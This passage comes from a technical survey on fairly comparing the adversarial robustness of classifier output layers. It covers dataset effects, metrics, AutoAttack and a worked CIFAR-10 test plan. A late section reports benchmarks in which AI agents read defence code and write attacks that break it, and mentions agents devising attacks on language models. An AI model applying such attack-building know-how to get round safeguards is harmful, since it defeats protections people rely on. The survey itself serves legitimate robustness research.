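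Shrinking images also changes the problem. Khan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used 64 × 64 versions of ImageNet pictures, which have about a twelfth as many values as the usual 224 × 224. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training on a 12-class version of ImageNet gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at 256 × 256 than on shrunken copies, even though the theory about dimension suggests that smaller pictures should be easier to defend. Shrinking apparently removed detail that mattered more than the protection gained.

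### Natural accuracy, targets and test samples

Robust accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy, which differs between datasets. Khan and colleagues' linear layer has a natural accuracy of 98% on MNIST but 73% on Imagenette, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the Imagenette images before any attack. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured the share of images whose predicted class, right or wrong, the attack could not change. On CIFAR-10 with p = 16, this share was 98.4%, while accuracy under attack was 79.4%, so the classifier made nearly all of its errors without the attack too. On the original images the two figures were 43.6% and 43.2%, so the attack caused most of the errors.

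Some papers leave out images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, as Tuna and colleagues did. If a classifier has 80% natural accuracy and resists attack on half of the images it gets right, it scores 50% by this method, but its robust accuracy over all images is 40%.

On ImageNet, testers sometimes use targeted attacks with a random target class, because an untargeted attack can succeed trivially by making the classifier confuse two breeds of dog. Targeted attacks are harder, so the measured accuracy is higher than it would be under untargeted attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that a targeted attack needs only a slightly larger ℓ2 change, and that the difference shrinks as images get larger. But when the size of the change is limited, even a small difference can affect the measured accuracy if many images need a change close to that limit.

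Strong attacks on large images are slow, so testers may use only a sample of the test set. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±1 percentage point with 10,000 images, ±3 with 1,000 and ±6 with 300. A two-point lead on 1,000 ImageNet images is therefore weaker evidence than the same lead on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images.

### Drops, ratios and rankings

Papers often summarise robustness by how much accuracy falls under attack. The choice of formula can decide which layer wins, as in this invented case:

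| | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Error under attack ÷ natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 33% | 4.0 |
| Layer B | 80% | 52% | 28 points | 35% | 2.4 |
| Always answers "cat" | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0% | 1.0 |

B has the smaller absolute drop and the smaller error ratio, while A has the smaller relative drop. A is also right more often, both with and without an attack. The useless third classifier scores better than both on all three summaries, because each summary favors classifiers whose accuracy is already low without an attack.

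Whether an output layer seems to help more on one dataset than another can depend on how the gain is measured. When Brown and colleagues ran iterative FGSM on naturally trained networks, their graph learning layer was more accurate than softmax by 5 percentage points on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10, so it seems to help far more on photographs. But softmax made 2.4 times as many errors as the graph learning layer on MNIST and 2.0 times as many on CIFAR-10, so by that measure the layer seems to help slightly more on MNIST. Averaging either measure over the two datasets would hide this disagreement, and neither measure corrects for the weakness of the attacks.

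### Comparisons that still work

Two output layers can be compared within one dataset if they share the images, budget and feature extractor. Across datasets, we can check whether the same layer wins, but not compare the size of its lead. In Khan and colleagues' 2026 study, the prototype layer with the Lipschitz penalty came first under PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on Imagenette. The study's raw percentages cannot be compared across datasets, because the MNIST network has fewer layers and features than the other two and was attacked with 40 steps of PGD instead of 20.

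Researchers have to vary a single property of the same pictures to learn why results differ between datasets. Ding and colleagues did this with pixel values in 2019, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did it with resolution in 2026. Neither study compared output layers, so nobody yet knows whether a prototype or graph-based layer would keep its advantage if the resolution of the same photographs increased from 32 to 224 pixels across.

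## What does a fair comparison of two output layers require?

A fair comparison changes only the output layer and attacks both versions equally well. The second condition is harder to meet because an attack that is strong against one output layer can be weak against another. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers in 2017 tested attacks designed for their own defence, but nearly all did by 2020. Yet they broke thirteen defences using techniques that were already well known.

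### Train both layers under the same conditions

The tester first has to decide whether to freeze the feature extractor. Frozen features isolate the decision rule. If each network instead trains through its own output layer, the result also includes the layer's effect on the features. That is more useful to someone choosing a layer, but it doesn't reveal where a gain comes from. Doing both gives four networks. Suppose their accuracies under attack were:

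| | Softmax layer on top | Prototype layer on top |
|---|---|---|
| Features trained through softmax | 48% | 49% |
| Features trained through prototypes | 51% | 52% |

In this invented case, the prototype layer's decision rule adds one point and its effect on the features adds three.

A fair comparison on frozen features requires fitting both output layers afresh. Khan and colleagues refitted every output layer except softmax. Their support vector machine beat softmax by five points in natural accuracy on Imagenette, but that lead could come from its training loss or simply from the refitting. Refitting softmax as well would have separated the two explanations.

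The two layers also need the same data, training time and tuning effort. Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 20 equally good settings will then look about 0.9 points better than a single setting, just by luck. Each layer should therefore get the same number of trials, scored on images held out from the training set. If the score is accuracy under attack, the attack has to be strong, because a weak attack favours settings that mask the gradient.

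### Write an attack loss for each layer

The attack should work in raw pixels, so that normalisation doesn't change the budget. It also needs a loss that rises exactly when the prediction gets closer to failing. If a layer gives each class a score s and returns the class with the highest, the loss for turning class y into class i is

sᵢ − s_y

For a layer that returns the nearest prototype, the score can be minus the squared distance, which makes the loss d_y² − dᵢ². With one prototype per class, the distance from the features to the boundary between y and i is (dᵢ² − d_y²) divided by twice the distance between the two prototypes, as shown earlier. That divisor is the same for every image, so the loss rises exactly when the features move closer to the boundary. The GLVQ loss can rise even when the features get no closer, as it did for the toy cat picture.

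The divisor varies between wrong classes, so the class with the smallest difference may not have the nearest boundary. If the differences are 12 for dog and 15 for ship, and the cat prototype lies 3 from dog's and 10 from ship's, the dog boundary is 2 away and the ship boundary is 0.75 away, which makes ship the easier target.

If a layer applies a sigmoid, tanh or softmax to its scores, the attacker can search for adversarial images using the scores from before that function, then check each image on the full network. A graph-based layer has no such earlier scores. If its gradient vanishes, the attacker can instead alter an image so that its features match those of an image from another class, as Tramèr and colleagues did against other defences.

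### Attack every class, from several starting points

A multi-targeted attack runs once for each wrong class and succeeds if any run changes the prediction. Suppose a classifier's logit for cat is 1 higher than for dog and 2 higher than for ship. Raising one pixel by a reduces cat's lead over dog to 1 − 2a, and raising another by b reduces its lead over ship to 2 − 10b. Each pixel can change by at most 0.3. An attack that always targets the highest-scoring wrong class changes only the first pixel and fails, because cat still leads dog by 0.4. An attack that targets ship raises the second pixel by 0.3 and succeeds, because cat's lead over ship becomes 2 − 3 = −1.

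Random starts also help, because from some starting points ship is closer to cat than dog is. Here this happens in one start out of three, so an attack with five random starts would still miss the adversarial example 13% of the time.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts, all using the same self-adjusting PGD. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted runs found more adversarial examples for 35 of 36 networks. For one CIFAR-10 network they lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. But on MNIST the untargeted restarts did better on six of nine networks, so a thorough test uses both.

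With nine targets, five starts and 100 steps, an image may need 4,500 gradient computations. Many need far fewer, because the attacker can stop as soon as one run succeeds. To check that the attack has run long enough, the tester can double the steps and see whether accuracy falls further. Even small reductions in computation can matter when the two layers' accuracies are close. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies were about 0.5% above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. By comparison, the whole gain from hypersphere embedding under the adapted attack was 0.9 points.

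### What AutoAttack does and where it fails

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the tester has nothing to tune. It counts an image as broken if any of four attacks succeeds:

- AutoPGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps. The first steps are twice the size of the budget. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
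- AutoPGD with a difference of logits ratio runs against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest successful perturbation, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and sees only the class scores, never a gradient.

The ratio for a target class t is

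−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Like the untargeted ratio described earlier, it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The fourth logit is there because the untargeted version divides by z₁ − z₃. If the target ranked third and y first, that version would equal −1 whatever the logits were, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

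Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the 49 published defences mentioned earlier and found accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure for 13 of them. Only a network by Qin and colleagues did not fall below its reported figure. Qin and colleagues had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with much less computation.

The four attacks often give different results. The table shows accuracy under each attack for five of the networks, at perturbation sizes of 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The class-centre networks appear to use the Max-Mahalanobis loss discussed earlier.

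| Network | Unaltered | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Class centres, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Class centres with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 57.1% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
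| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

The cross-entropy attack is nearly as effective as the full set of four attacks against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but it leaves the class-centre network with 89.5% accuracy when the true figure is zero. Testing with cross-entropy alone would therefore rank the two output layers in the wrong order. The problem remains after adversarial training. The adversarially trained class-centre network leads Mądry and colleagues' network by 12 points under the cross-entropy attack but trails slightly under all four attacks.

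AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate a defence's robustness. It left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% with an attack adapted to the abrupt changes in that network's output. AutoAttack may overestimate the robustness of graph-based layers too, since their scores change abruptly when an image gets new neighbours.

A layer that squeezes its scores into a narrow range could defeat all four attacks. Suppose ten sigmoid outputs have rounded to one 1 and nine 0s. The logit ratio is then −1 for every target and stays there under small changes, so its gradient is zero. The gradients for cross-entropy and FAB are also zero, and Square Attack gets the same scores from every change it tries. AutoAttack therefore needs the scores from before the sigmoid. For a layer based on codewords, it needs one score per class instead of one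 per bit.

Some graph-based layers may draw new base images for each batch, which makes their predictions partly random. For random classifiers, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and leave out the FAB attack because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different draw can restore the correct class. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

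### Add attacks that avoid the layer's gradient

The easiest extra attack uses a softmax twin, a network with the same feature extractor as the original but a softmax output layer. The tester attacks the twin and tries the resulting images on the original network. If the two share frozen features, they differ only in the last layer, so many of the images should fool both. The tester should also try images made against the original network on the twin, or one layer will face more attacks than the other.

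The tester can also make adversarial images on a substitute model trained on the defended network's outputs, then try them on the defended network, as Mahmood and colleagues did with error-correcting codes. They warn that masking can stop gradient-free attacks that rely on class scores, such as Square Attack. HopSkipJump avoids this weakness because it uses only the predicted class and finds the boundary by trial.

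### Pool the attacks and measure the variation

For each image, the tester keeps the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These pooled distances give an accuracy curve for each layer and a standard for judging each attack. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, scores attacks this way. Its scores help in choosing a good implementation, but they may not carry over to a new output layer, as the cross-entropy column above shows. A tester can score the attacks in the same way on the two layers under comparison. If PGD's distances are close to the pooled distances on softmax but much larger than them on prototypes, a comparison based on PGD alone favours the prototypes.

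A fair comparison should use the same test images for both layers, because pairing the results makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, under attack, the classifier labels 520 of 1,000 images correctly with one layer and 500 with the other. If it labels 40 images correctly only with the first layer and 20 only with the second, the difference of 20 is 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. If those counts are 210 and 190, the same difference is only one standard error.

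This calculation covers only the choice of images. Training again from a new random start may change the result more than the choice of images does, so each layer needs several training runs. In the five runs by Khan and colleagues, any two training sets share three quarters of their images, so the runs are not fully independent. The attacks also vary, as the shifting Carlini-Wagner distances that Khan and colleagues reported on Imagenette showed.

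### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, but a weaker one against using AI agents, which can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

Two of the researchers behind the 2020 statement, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped to test such agents. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 51 working implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it brings accuracy below half its natural level within the usual ℓ∞ budget. It works in four stages, and the model that did best on the published defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this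 far:

| Stage | Published defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful iterative attack | 11 |

Masked gradients were a major obstacle. In one case the agent couldn't differentiate one part, so it substituted an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When masking caused an iterative attack to fail, the agents never found the right fix. Testing unusual output layers requires the ability to fix such failures.

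Newer models did better within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and a group of agents together broke 37%. The group broke 87% of the simplified defences. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some defences really work. For instance, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network falls from 87.1% to 44.0% under AutoAttack, but the network would count as unbroken because it keeps just over half its accuracy. The agents are more than a year old, so 37% probably understates what current ones can do.

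Research since then has used agents to improve attacks as well as to apply them. *ARMOR* (2026) uses language models to tune and blend three image attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, for each picture. In *Claudini* (2026), agents attacked language models with methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones but contained no fundamentally new idea. Tramèr and colleagues also worked mostly by choosing and adjusting known techniques by hand, so their claim that this cannot be automated now looks too strong.

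Anyone can verify an agent's successful attack by running the altered images through the classifier, but an agent's failure is weak evidence that a layer resists attack, because the agent may have missed an attack that a person would find. Agents are therefore useful as additional attackers, provided they get the same amount of time and number of attempts on each layer.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small image perturbations, often because the tests lacked rigour. It considers the situation worse for large language models, where the problems are less clearly defined. Comparing output layers is one of the toy problems. The attack budget and the criterion for success are exact, so the difficulty lies in finding the best attack.

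### A worked plan: softmax against prototypes

Here is how a tester could compare softmax with a layer that has one prototype per class, using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

1. Set aside 5,000 training images for tuning, and allow ten settings for each layer.
2. Rewrite the prototype layer as a linear layer with weights 2w and constants −‖w‖². Both layers then produce ordinary logits, and the same attack program suits both.
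3. Adversarially train five extractors through softmax and five through the prototype layer, at 8/255. Use the difference of logits as the training attack's loss in both cases.
4. Freeze all ten extractors and fit a new softmax layer and a new prototype layer on each. This gives 20 networks.
5. Draw 1,000 test images at random and use them for every network. Record natural accuracy.
6. Attack in raw pixels at 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, with nine targets, five random starts and 100 steps. Double the steps until accuracy falls by less than half a point.
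7. Run AutoAttack on the images that survive, then HopSkipJump. Also transfer adversarial images between the two networks on each extractor.
8. Count an image as broken at a given budget if any attack succeeded at that budget or a smaller one, and plot the curves.
9. Compare the two layers on each extractor to measure the effect of the decision rule. Compare extractors trained through different layers, with the same kind of layer on top, to measure the effect on the features.

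The tester should choose the main perturbation budget (for example, 8/255) in advance. If the two decision rules were equally good, the prototype layer would lead on all five softmax-trained extractors only about one time in 32.

At a single budget, step 6 takes at most 90 million gradient computations for the 20 networks, before any doubling. Seven-step adversarial training on 45,000 images takes 360,000 gradient computations per pass, so the attack needs at most as many as 250 training passes, or 25 for each extractor.

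With several prototypes per class, the layer is no longer linear and step 2 doesn't apply. The attacker then needs a separate run for each wrong-class prototype, with the loss measured at each iteration against the nearest prototype of the correct class.
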